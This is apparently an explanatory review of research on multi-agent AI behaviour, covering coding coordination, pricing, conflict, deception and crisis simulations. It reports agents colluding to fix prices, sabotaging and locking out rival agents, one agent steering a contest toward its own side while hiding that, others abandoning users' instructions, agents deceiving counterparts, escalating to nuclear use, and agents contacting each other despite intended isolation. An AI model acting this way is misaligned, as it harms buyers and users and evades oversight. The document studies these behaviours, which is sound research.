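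Information is harder to equalise than workload, because one agent with both tasks knows more than either member of a pair. *The Specification Gap* (2026) tried to separate the effect of missing information from that of coordination. Agents that split a programming task did 25 to 30 percentage points worse than a single agent, even with full specifications, partly because they had to guess how the program stored its data, while the single agent could see it. The study attributes 11 to 15 points to the missing information and 16 to 20 to coordination.

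Baselines also go out of date. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 260 combinations of models and team structures, which found that the benefits of collaboration could shrink as single agents improved.

### Two features, two agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had one feature to add, saw only its own instructions and worked on its own copy of the code. The two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. In the baseline, a single agent added both features.

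Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent. The percentages below come from their published counts and are slightly higher. Retention is the fraction of the single agent's performance that remains when two agents split the work, adjusted for task difficulty.

| | One agent | Two agents | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
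| **GPT-5** | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| **MiniMax-M2** | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| **Qwen3-Coder** | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
| **Qwen3-Instruct** | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

Better programmers didn't keep more of their performance. The weakest model has the highest retention, but it had little to lose.

Splitting the work is not the problem in itself. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under constraints where agents solved three out of ten. When they considered only tasks where each agent could add its own feature working alone, even the best models failed about half of them as a pair.

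Letting the agents message each other didn't help much. With an ordinary merge, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 14% to 20%. But when a program resolved the simpler conflicts, the pairs succeeded 28% of the time with or without messages. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, largely to avoid conflicts that software could have fixed afterwards.

The agents were fairly good at agreeing where each would work. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. They were worse at agreeing what to build. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use, and the result failed.

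Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 26%, the agents didn't communicate properly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. The other 42% were failures of expectation, in which an agent had heard its partner's plan but still acted as if the partner's code would not exist. These failures show the gap between literal and functional theory of mind again, this time in agents with no reason to deceive each other. Khatua and colleagues suspect training is partly responsible, because it teaches models to distrust claims they can't check, and neither agent could see the other's copy of the code.

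In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The test had no one-agent baseline, and if each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable. A 68.6% success rate for two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, so coordination probably got harder.

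### Later models and a flawed benchmark

In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5. A single agent succeeded on 56% of the tasks and two equal agents on 51%, so the gap had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. Better prediction may explain only part of the improvement, because the new pairs could also share code through Git.

Some tasks were also unfair. *Relic* (2026) reports an audit that found flawed specifications in 183 of the 652. In one, a setting was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the hidden tests, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The auditors had a stake in the results because they were comparing a system of their own, but the three GPT-5.5 arrangements finish in the same order with or without the flawed tasks. The table excludes the flawed tasks, except in the GPT-5 row.

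| | One agent | Two equal agents | Two agents with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, 652 tasks** | 48% | 28% | – |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks** | 55% | 28% | 60% |
| **GPT-5.5, 469 tasks** | 66% | 59% | 74% |

The extra structure for Opus 4.6 was *Relic*'s system, in which agents turn repeated problems into rules that software enforces. For GPT-5.5, it was a lead agent that merged the work, plus a shared task list and notes. Removing the notes cut successes from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46.

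The GPT-5.5 pairs without a lead failed in a new way. In 32% of tasks, the agents copied each other's work until they had identical versions, and lost one of the two features. Evidently, agents can fail because they pay too much attention to their partners, as well as too little.

In November, Mediratta and colleagues made the problem harder by giving the agents requests from two people who hadn't consulted each other. Some requests were complementary, so the two pieces of code had to fit together. Others were contradictory, so the obvious solutions clashed, although a joint solution existed. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

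| | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 86% |
| **Two agents, one after the other** | 54% | 77% |
| **At once, unaware of each other** | 16% | 57% |
| **At once, aware of each other** | 26% | 60% |
| **At once, with messages** | 20% | 63% |
| **At once, with messages and both requests** | 56% | 83% |

A newer model's success rate can still fall by more than half when it works alongside a copy of itself. These tasks were chosen to be hard, so the results don't show how often such clashes occur in practice.

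The messages were better than those in CooperBench. In 88% of conversations about contradictory requests, the agents discussed the code that was in dispute, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But about a third of all messages went unread, and agents read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. The software may partly explain this, because CooperBench put each new message straight into the recipient's prompt, while these agents had to check for messages themselves.

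When both agents knew both requests, they usually decided which of them would write the disputed code. When they did, 61% of attempts succeeded, compared with 29% of the rest. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes a task in which eight agents each performed one step of a calculation. Every attempt failed because the agents discussed but never settled a rounding convention that fell between two agents' steps.

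### Avoiding conflict by avoiding each other

Anthropic tested larger teams by asking 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. To add its work to the shared version, an agent opened a pull request, which somebody had to merge. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the teams merged and how much the agents shared code. An agent's sharing score is 0 if nobody else writes in its files, and close to 1 if it mostly makes small additions to files that others wrote.

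| | Requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6** | Few, especially in large teams | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| **Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview** | Most | Very low |
| **Sonnet 5** | Most | Relatively high |

In the teams of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 requests respectively and abandoned many of them after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this by hardly working together, since the typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Dividing work by file, as human programmers often do, can be sensible unless the parts have to fit together closely. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged at a high rate.

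All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand. The merge rate therefore measures how smoothly a team worked, not how good its game was. Anthropic also reports no results for a single agent building the same game, so we can't tell whether 80 agents did better than one would have.

Prompts that assigned roles, or made one agent the CEO, changed little. Having a lead agent worked well in CooperBench, but that lead had the specific job of merging the two features and testing the result. A title without such a job may not do much to help the other agents coordinate.

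Agents can sometimes organise themselves without any such prompt. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation made contact and worked together on large projects, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

### Why copies fail together

An agent can predict what a copy of itself will do by asking what it would do in the copy's place. This is useful when the agents need to make the same choice. For example, two copies choosing between two file formats may pick the same one without communicating, because both find it the more natural choice.

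Similarity becomes a problem when agents need to choose differently. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in the shared repository. Better prediction wouldn't necessarily have helped, because if every copy foresees the clash and switches to its second choice, they clash again. The copies need something to distinguish them, such as an assigned number, or they need to choose at random, which models did poorly in Yang's horse-racing game.

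The same likeness makes errors arrive together. Suppose each of *n* agents makes a bad choice with probability *q*. Then

chance that all choose badly = *q*ⁿ if they err independently, or *q* if they always err together

With five agents and *q* = 0.1, this chance is 1 in 100,000 for independent agents and 1 in 10 for perfect copies. The average number of bad choices is 0.5 in both cases, so a tester who reported only the average error rate would miss the difference. Adding more copies to check the work would also give little protection.

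Anthropic saw several failures of this kind. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected together, which cut everyone's rewards. In another experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate except through the system. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second, which would have been a nuisance from one agent but made the system nearly useless when the whole group did it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

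These experiments are close to the worst case, because the agents used the same model and had very similar instructions. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, but still less than among people. The coding pairs above were also copies of the same model. Self-play can't show how well an agent coordinates with another developer's model, which may be harder to predict but less likely to make the same mistake.

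### Knowing whom to believe

An agent in a team often has to rely on what others report. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripts, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

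There were two baselines. One trusted every report, and the other ignored the liar as soon as the contradictions made it identifiable. A model's score can then be expressed as

share of the gap recovered = (model − trusting baseline) ÷ (ideal baseline − trusting baseline)

If trusting everybody gave 60% accuracy and the ideal listener reached 90%, a model at 75% would have recovered half the gap. Newer models recovered more of the gap than older ones. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the route decisions, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. This tests revision, the last step in strategic competence. A scout that lied only when nobody could check would be harder to catch than these scripted ones.

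Sometimes an agent should believe the one member of a group who disagrees. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Ann looks better to each agent, but together they have four points for Ben and three for Ann. They will choose correctly only if each agent shares the point it alone knows and the others take it seriously.

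Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this type per model, covering decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property. A majority of the group chose the better option in about 85% of discussions among Mythos 5 agents, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. Four agents voting at random would reach that majority 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so discussion gave most of the other models little or no advantage over chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, even with the weaker models, so the groups were failing to share or use the facts.

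We can't tell from the votes alone whether an agent failed to see that its fact mattered or saw it and kept quiet. Both are possible, since o3 withheld information in Yadav and colleagues' experiment even though it had nothing to lose by sharing it. Anthropic thinks every model it tested understands in the abstract that a consensus can be wrong, but isn't disposed to act on this without a prompt.

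A model can't fix both problems just by becoming more sceptical or more trusting. More scepticism would help it catch the lying scout but make it more likely to dismiss a colleague who reports an unusual fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it must, to some extent, be judging when trust is warranted.

### Which failures better agents avoid

Greater strategic competence has probably reduced the failures that an agent can avoid by reasoning better about information it already has. Newer models are better at spotting a source that others contradict, and their messages to partners are more often about the right thing. Mythos 5 groups are much better than groups of any other model tested at using facts that only one member holds. Stronger models also seem to cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for groups of robots and other physical agents, average success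 fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. All this evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in many ways besides strategic competence.

The low rate of conflict among Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents is harder to attribute to better coordination, because the agents kept to their own files and so had little need to coordinate. Opus 4.8 still did badly when two people's requests forced its agents to change the same code.

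Better prediction may never be enough to remove two failures that have persisted. Copies that all reason equally well can still make the same choice at the same moment. Agents also can't use prediction alone to choose between two equally good ways of dividing the work, as with the two file formats. A person or a simple program can often make that choice for them. Having two Opus 4.8 agents work one after the other instead of at once raised success on contradictory requests from 16% to 54%, with about the same number of tokens. But Mediratta and colleagues warn that taking turns is impractical when hundreds of agents share the same code.

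## Testing agents in competition and conflict

When several shops let agents set their prices, customers are better off if the agents fail to cooperate. The same is true of any contest in which a deal among some agents harms someone else. Tests of competition therefore have to record both whether the agents reach an agreement and whom it harms.

### When a high price can last

Suppose two or more sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. In a single round, any price above cost gives a rival a reason to undercut it, so the price falls to cost. If the sellers compete repeatedly, each may keep its price above cost because it expects a cut to start a price war. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the condition under which sellers can sustain such prices.

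Let π be the sellers' joint profit per round at the high price, and let δ be the weight each seller puts on the next round compared with the present one. A seller that keeps its price high earns an equal share every round:

π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π ÷ (*n*(1 − δ))

A seller that goes slightly lower takes the whole market once and earns π. After that the price stays at cost and it earns nothing. Keeping the price high is at least as good when π ÷ (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

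δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To keep the price high, two sellers must each give future profit a weight of at least 1/2, three sellers 2/3 and eight sellers 7/8. If three sellers jointly make $150 a day, each can cut its price and take about $150 today, or keep earning $50 a day for as long as the high price lasts. With eight sellers the daily share falls to $18.75, so a cut is more tempting and each seller has less to lose from the price war.

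Impatience is unlikely to stop automated sellers from keeping prices high. If δ reflects only the interest rate, eight sellers can hold the price as long as interest is below 1/7, or about 14%, per round. An agent that changes its prices daily faces a tiny fraction of that. The arrangement can still fail if a seller doesn't notice a rival's cut, the sellers don't settle on a price, or new sellers enter the market. The condition also shows only that a high price *can* last. As Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory doesn't predict which of the possible outcomes an industry will reach, which is why the experiments matter.

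### What pricing agents do

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on explicit price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

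The first result is hard to dispute because the agents wrote down their agreement. The second is less clear. Anthropic describes it as collusion, but competing sellers of identical goods also match each other's prices, at a level close to cost. Anthropic's account doesn't include the price the agents settled on.

Economists studied the problem before language models could run a shop. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two programs using Q-learning, a method for gradually learning which action pays best, learned on their own to set prices above the competitive level. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. In a real market, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

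Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these drawbacks led Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer to ask, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), whether language models would collude without the same drawbacks. They found that language-model agents also reached high prices without being told to collude.

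*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested how easily such high prices break down. The sellers were agents running on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They offered similar but not identical products, so even the competitive price was somewhat above cost. The prompt specified how far ahead each agent should look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
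|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **Two short-sighted agents** | about 0% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Two agents, one with less market data** | 7% |
| **One patient agent, one Q-learning program** | 2% to 8% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

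The fall from three sellers to five fits the theory, though the rise from two to three does not. Anthropic's agents agreed on a price in groups of up to eight, perhaps because a private channel makes this much easier. The two experiments also used different models and products, so the channel may not be the whole explanation.

The program around the model also affects how agents compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents sold identical goods. Agents that chose one price every round, after reading the full record of their own and their rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated a set of odds for choosing each price. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. An audit that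 examined only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

### Telling collusion from choosing alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice without any strategic reason, as the coordination tests showed, so equal prices are weak evidence of collusion. High prices are stronger evidence but not proof. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a simple learning rule that uses only its own past profits. Two copies of UCB kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed, although UCB doesn't model its rival and can't threaten it. Most other learning rules ended up near cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

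A more direct test is to make one seller cut its price for a round and watch the others. If the fear of a price war is holding the price up, the others should cut their own prices by enough, and for long enough, to wipe out the first seller's gain, and then return to the high price. Sellers that arrived at the same price independently may adjust their prices in response to lost sales, but they have no reason to punish the one that cut its price.

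A tester can also remove something the threat depends on. Keppo and colleagues found that two short-sighted agents, which don't care about a future price war, priced at the competitive level. An agent that can't see its rivals' prices has trouble detecting a price cut, and limiting one agent's data reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. If the sellers had merely been making similar choices, neither change should have mattered so much.

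Testers need to examine competing sellers together. Suppose two sellers each charge a high price on half of all days and a low price on the other half, and a buyer always picks the cheaper one. If the sellers choose their days independently, the buyer pays the high price on a quarter of days. If both use the same public data to choose the same days, the buyer pays the high price on half of them. Each seller's record looks the same in both cases. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that agents from two firms can become linked in this way without exchanging messages, because they run on the same underlying model. Buyers pay more whether or not this is called collusion, though the remedy may differ.

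Predicting rivals appears to cause some of the harm. The same model charged 22% more when it had reason to think about later rounds, and avoiding destructive price wars was prominent in the patient agents' stated reasons. But prices can stay high without any such prediction, as they did with UCB, and pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Skill can also push prices down, which is what customers want. Some of the language-model agents that Bichler and colleagues tested earned their profits against slower learning programs by undercutting them.

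### Three agents with clashing instructions

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents come into conflict only because people gave them incompatible tasks. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. Nobody told the agents about one another. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

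Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stand down or settled the matter in some other way.
- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

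With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never settled.

The truce rate measures only how an episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before the agents undid this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models were not strictly better at resolving conflicts, because their greater skill also let them take forceful action sooner. An operator comparing models should therefore consider how much damage the agents did as well as how many truces they reached.

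The truces began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. If an agent finds its work replaced, it makes sense to defend itself if it believes an attacker was responsible, but to ask about the change if it believes a colleague was following different instructions. An agent that wrongly assumes an attack and retaliates gives the other agent good reason to think it is under attack too, which reinforces both agents' mistaken beliefs. In the successful episodes, agents often left messages explaining the conflict, apologised for their earlier behaviour, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

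Anthropic suspects that such truces have two components. The first is consistently considering what the others think and how they will react, which is strategic competence. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on repeatedly failing to do this. The second is the judgment to stop and defer to a person when instructions conflict, which is closer to a disposition. The experiment didn't vary the two separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

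In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to let a performance contest decide which language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so two users would have lost what they had asked for. Predicting how others would react helped the agents end the conflict, but it also helped one of them tilt the contest in its own favour.

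In this experiment, bad predictions fuelled the conflict and better ones often ended it, though sometimes only after an agent had used force. The experiment is also fairly good evidence of how agents tend to behave, because the task was ordinary programming, the agents earned no points for defeating each other, and Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use. Its main limitation is that all three agents ran on the same model, so the result may not hold for agents from different developers.

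### Deceiving another agent

Many tests of deception use games that reward lying. A test shows that an agent is disposed to deceive only if the agent tells lies that the rules and instructions don't explain.

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) tested four models that are now old: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In one of two games, one agent played an AI system whose safety another agent was evaluating. The prompt described the system as misaligned and having to choose whether to confess or deceive.

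| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | 5 points | 0 points |
| **Deceive** | 15 points | −10 points |

All four models chose deception every time, even without an instruction to deceive. Three of them also fooled the evaluator every time.

The payoffs go a long way towards explaining this. Let *p* be the chance that the evaluator approves a system that deceives it, and *c* the chance that it approves one that confesses. Deception earns more on average if

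15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5*c*, or *p* > 0.4 + 0.2*c*

Even if the evaluator approved every confession, deception would be the better choice whenever it worked more than 60% of the time. The prompt also described the system as putting its own deployment above human welfare, and told it not to reveal whether it had chosen to confess or deceive until the evaluator had decided. It is hard to see how an agent could confess under that instruction. The 100% rate is therefore almost no evidence of how these models would behave under other instructions.

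The success rates also don't cleanly measure ability. Llama was the only model that sometimes failed, but its evaluator ran on GPT-4o, while the evaluators for the other three ran on Llama. Llama may have failed because it was worse at deceiving or because its evaluator was better at detecting deception.

Pham's other game was fairer. A consultant recommended one of two restaurants to a tourist who wanted authentic local food, and the less suitable restaurant paid the consultant a 20% commission. In the version without an instruction to deceive, the consultant was told to balance its business needs against its reputation.

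When the tourist fully trusted the consultant and the two had a history, three of the four models recommended the commission-paying restaurant in most trials, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 85% of them. Llama rarely tried to mislead a tourist who only partly trusted the consultant. Models that did try succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only 15 to 30 trials.

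This is better evidence of a disposition, because the consultant could have served its business honestly by protecting its reputation. But the deception took little strategic skill, since the tourist knew nothing about either restaurant and expected to book one that the consultant suggested. Better prediction might have helped the tourist more than the consultant, because a tourist who thought about the consultant's incentives could have asked about commissions.

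### Alliances and broken promises

An agent with several rivals needs to decide whom to trust, and for how long. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private and send troops to support each other, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

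Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI agents. O'Neill and colleagues then had agents play from the same starting positions. The table's "average agent" is the average across six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| **Deals accepted without a counteroffer** | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
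| **Promises of support per deal** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Agreements kept** | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| **Negotiations with a deceptive message** | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average agent but also deceived more often. A player can do both, because it can keep a non-aggression pact while lying about its goal. An evaluator who counted only broken promises would have rated Gemini more honest than average.

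People kept the fewest agreements, but the gap between them and the average agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much clearer. An early version of *Cooperate to Compete* described people as significantly less reliable than AI agents in general, but the conference abstract limits the claim to the best people and the best model. We can't compare how often people and agents lied, because O'Neill and colleagues identified deceptive messages from the agents' private reasoning and had no such record for people.

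They then changed the agents' instructions and played from 162 starting positions. The agents won 22.2% of games with the original instructions and 12.3% when they couldn't negotiate, so alliances helped. Telling an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%. The share of negotiations with deceptive messages rose from 21% to 83%, while the share of agreements the agent kept fell only from 71% to 62%.

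Deception therefore helped agents win, but perhaps no more than honest tactics did. Telling the agents to bargain aggressively raised the win rate to 30.9%, and so did telling them to seek more support. Over 162 games, the difference between that rate and the 32.7% for deception is about three wins. The agents' opponents were also easy to deceive, because typical agents closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations. An agent that better predicted when an ally would betray it could have lost less, but the same skill would also help it choose the best moment to betray others.

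Bluffing is a normal part of games like this and the rules allowed it, so a model that lies in a war game may not lie to a supplier. O'Neill and colleagues are more worried. They argue that a harmless-looking game was enough to bring out deception that the models would refuse if asked for it directly. If they are right, operators should be careful about describing real work as a contest with one winner.

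### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores.

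In 95% of the games, at least one side launched a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on military targets. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents turned severe but lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

Here, the best predictor was also the most willing to use nuclear weapons. Prediction error is the average distance between the predicted and actual actions on Payne's scale, so lower is better.

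| | Prediction error | Games won | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85 | 67% | 86% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 97 | 50% | 64% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 149 | 33% | 79% |

The table shows no sign that reading an opponent well leads to restraint, though three models are far too few to establish a pattern. Claude also seems to have used its credibility to its advantage. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but when it took mid-scale actions, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

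Bad predictions also did harm. With no deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its opponents kept predicting restraint because that was what they had seen, even when GPT-5.2 was about to lose and had little reason left to hold back. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma poses the same problem, because an opponent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do when no later rounds remain. An opponent that had predicted GPT-5.2's escalation might have offered a settlement or struck first.

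The rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat of strategic nuclear attack earned its full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One stated that failure to act first "means certain destruction", and another stated that backing down would make allies defect. Under these rules and prompts, a model's refusal to concede may show only that it understood the game.

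The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. This suggests that the models differ in disposition, at least within the game.

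The study had no human players for comparison, and leaders in a real crisis would have advisers, far more time and their own lives at stake. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That finding is a reason for concern, but the 95% figure isn't an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. A better test of disposition would run the same crises under rules that sometimes reward a concession, to see which models still refuse to make one.

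The effect of deadlines is probably the most useful result for people who test agents. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Still, a tester who ran only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 by far the safest of the three models.

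## Deploying agents among other agents

Suppose a firm wants an agent to buy its supplies. The firm can choose the model, but it has little say over which agents its suppliers use. It faces six decisions, and their order matters because the firm can't design a realistic test until it knows whom the agent will deal with, and it can't set sensible limits until it has seen the test results.

| Decision | Sign of failure |
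|---|---|
| **1. List the counterparts** | The agent keeps meeting kinds of counterpart that nobody tested |
| **2. Test against that mix** | Results in use are worse than in the tests |
| **3. Compare the agent's strength with theirs** | Deals with one supplier's agent are much worse than the rest |
| **4. Set rules and channels** | The agent breaks written rules when breaking them pays |
| **5. Decide when it must ask a person** | People approve every request without reading it |
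| **6. Retest after every model change** | Users notice a change in behaviour before the firm does |

### Listing the counterparts

The agent may meet copies of itself, agents from other developers, or people. Copies can turn up unexpectedly, because a supplier with no connection to the firm may use the same model.

Copies need a separate entry on the list because models may treat them differently. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Some models seemed to favour counterparts they recognised as themselves, but the experiments showed that identity wasn't the cause, because models cooperated just as much with a stranger they believed would choose as they did.

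*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) varied this belief directly by giving nine models a score for how similar their counterpart was. In an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and switched to always cooperating at a score between 60% and 80%. A GPT model defected at every score. A Claude model's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it stopped cooperating at higher scores.

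A simple calculation gives a switch in the same range. Let *s* be the chance that the counterpart makes the same choice as the agent. With the payoffs from the file swap, cooperating earns 3*s* on average, and defecting earns *s* + 5(1 − *s*). Cooperating is better when

3*s* > *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or *s* > 5/7 ≈ 71%

Under the standard analysis of the game, this reasoning is mistaken because the agent's choice doesn't cause the counterpart's. But two agents that both reason this way get 3 points each instead of 1.

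This tendency is useful in a team but harmful among competing sellers, who might keep prices high because each expects its copies to do the same. It also gives a dishonest counterpart a reason to claim it is the same model. The firm can check for this weakness by running the same negotiation with and without such a claim.

### Testing against the real mix

Once the firm has its list, it can weight its test results by how often the agent will meet each kind of counterpart:

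expected result = Σ (share of encounters with kind *i*) × (result against kind *i*)

Suppose half the agent's deals are with copies of itself, 30% with other developers' agents and 20% with people. If it reaches a good deal 90%, 70% and 60% of the time respectively, its expected overall rate is 78%. A firm that tested it only against copies of itself would have expected 90%.

The largest test of agents in dangerous situations, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), mostly used self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself. It turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the payoffs of a simple two-player game. The study tested 15 models and counted how often the two players' choices together gave the highest total payoff.

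| Game | The players' problem | Best total reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | They must pick the same option | 80% |
| **Chicken** | Each wants the other to back down, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| **Stag hunt** | A risky choice pays best, but only if both make it | 57% |
| **Battle of the sexes** | They must pick the same option but prefer different ones | 47% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Each gains by defecting whatever the other does | 47% |

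Across all the scenarios, the models missed the socially best action an average of 39% of the time. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.5 succeeding in 87% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 33%. More capable models didn't consistently do better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a language model wrote and filtered the scenarios, so the 39% is not an estimate of how often current agents fail in real use.

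Cross-play scores were 6 percentage points lower on average, and the most cooperative models had the largest drops. A model that cooperates with its copies can do badly when it is paired with one that defects.

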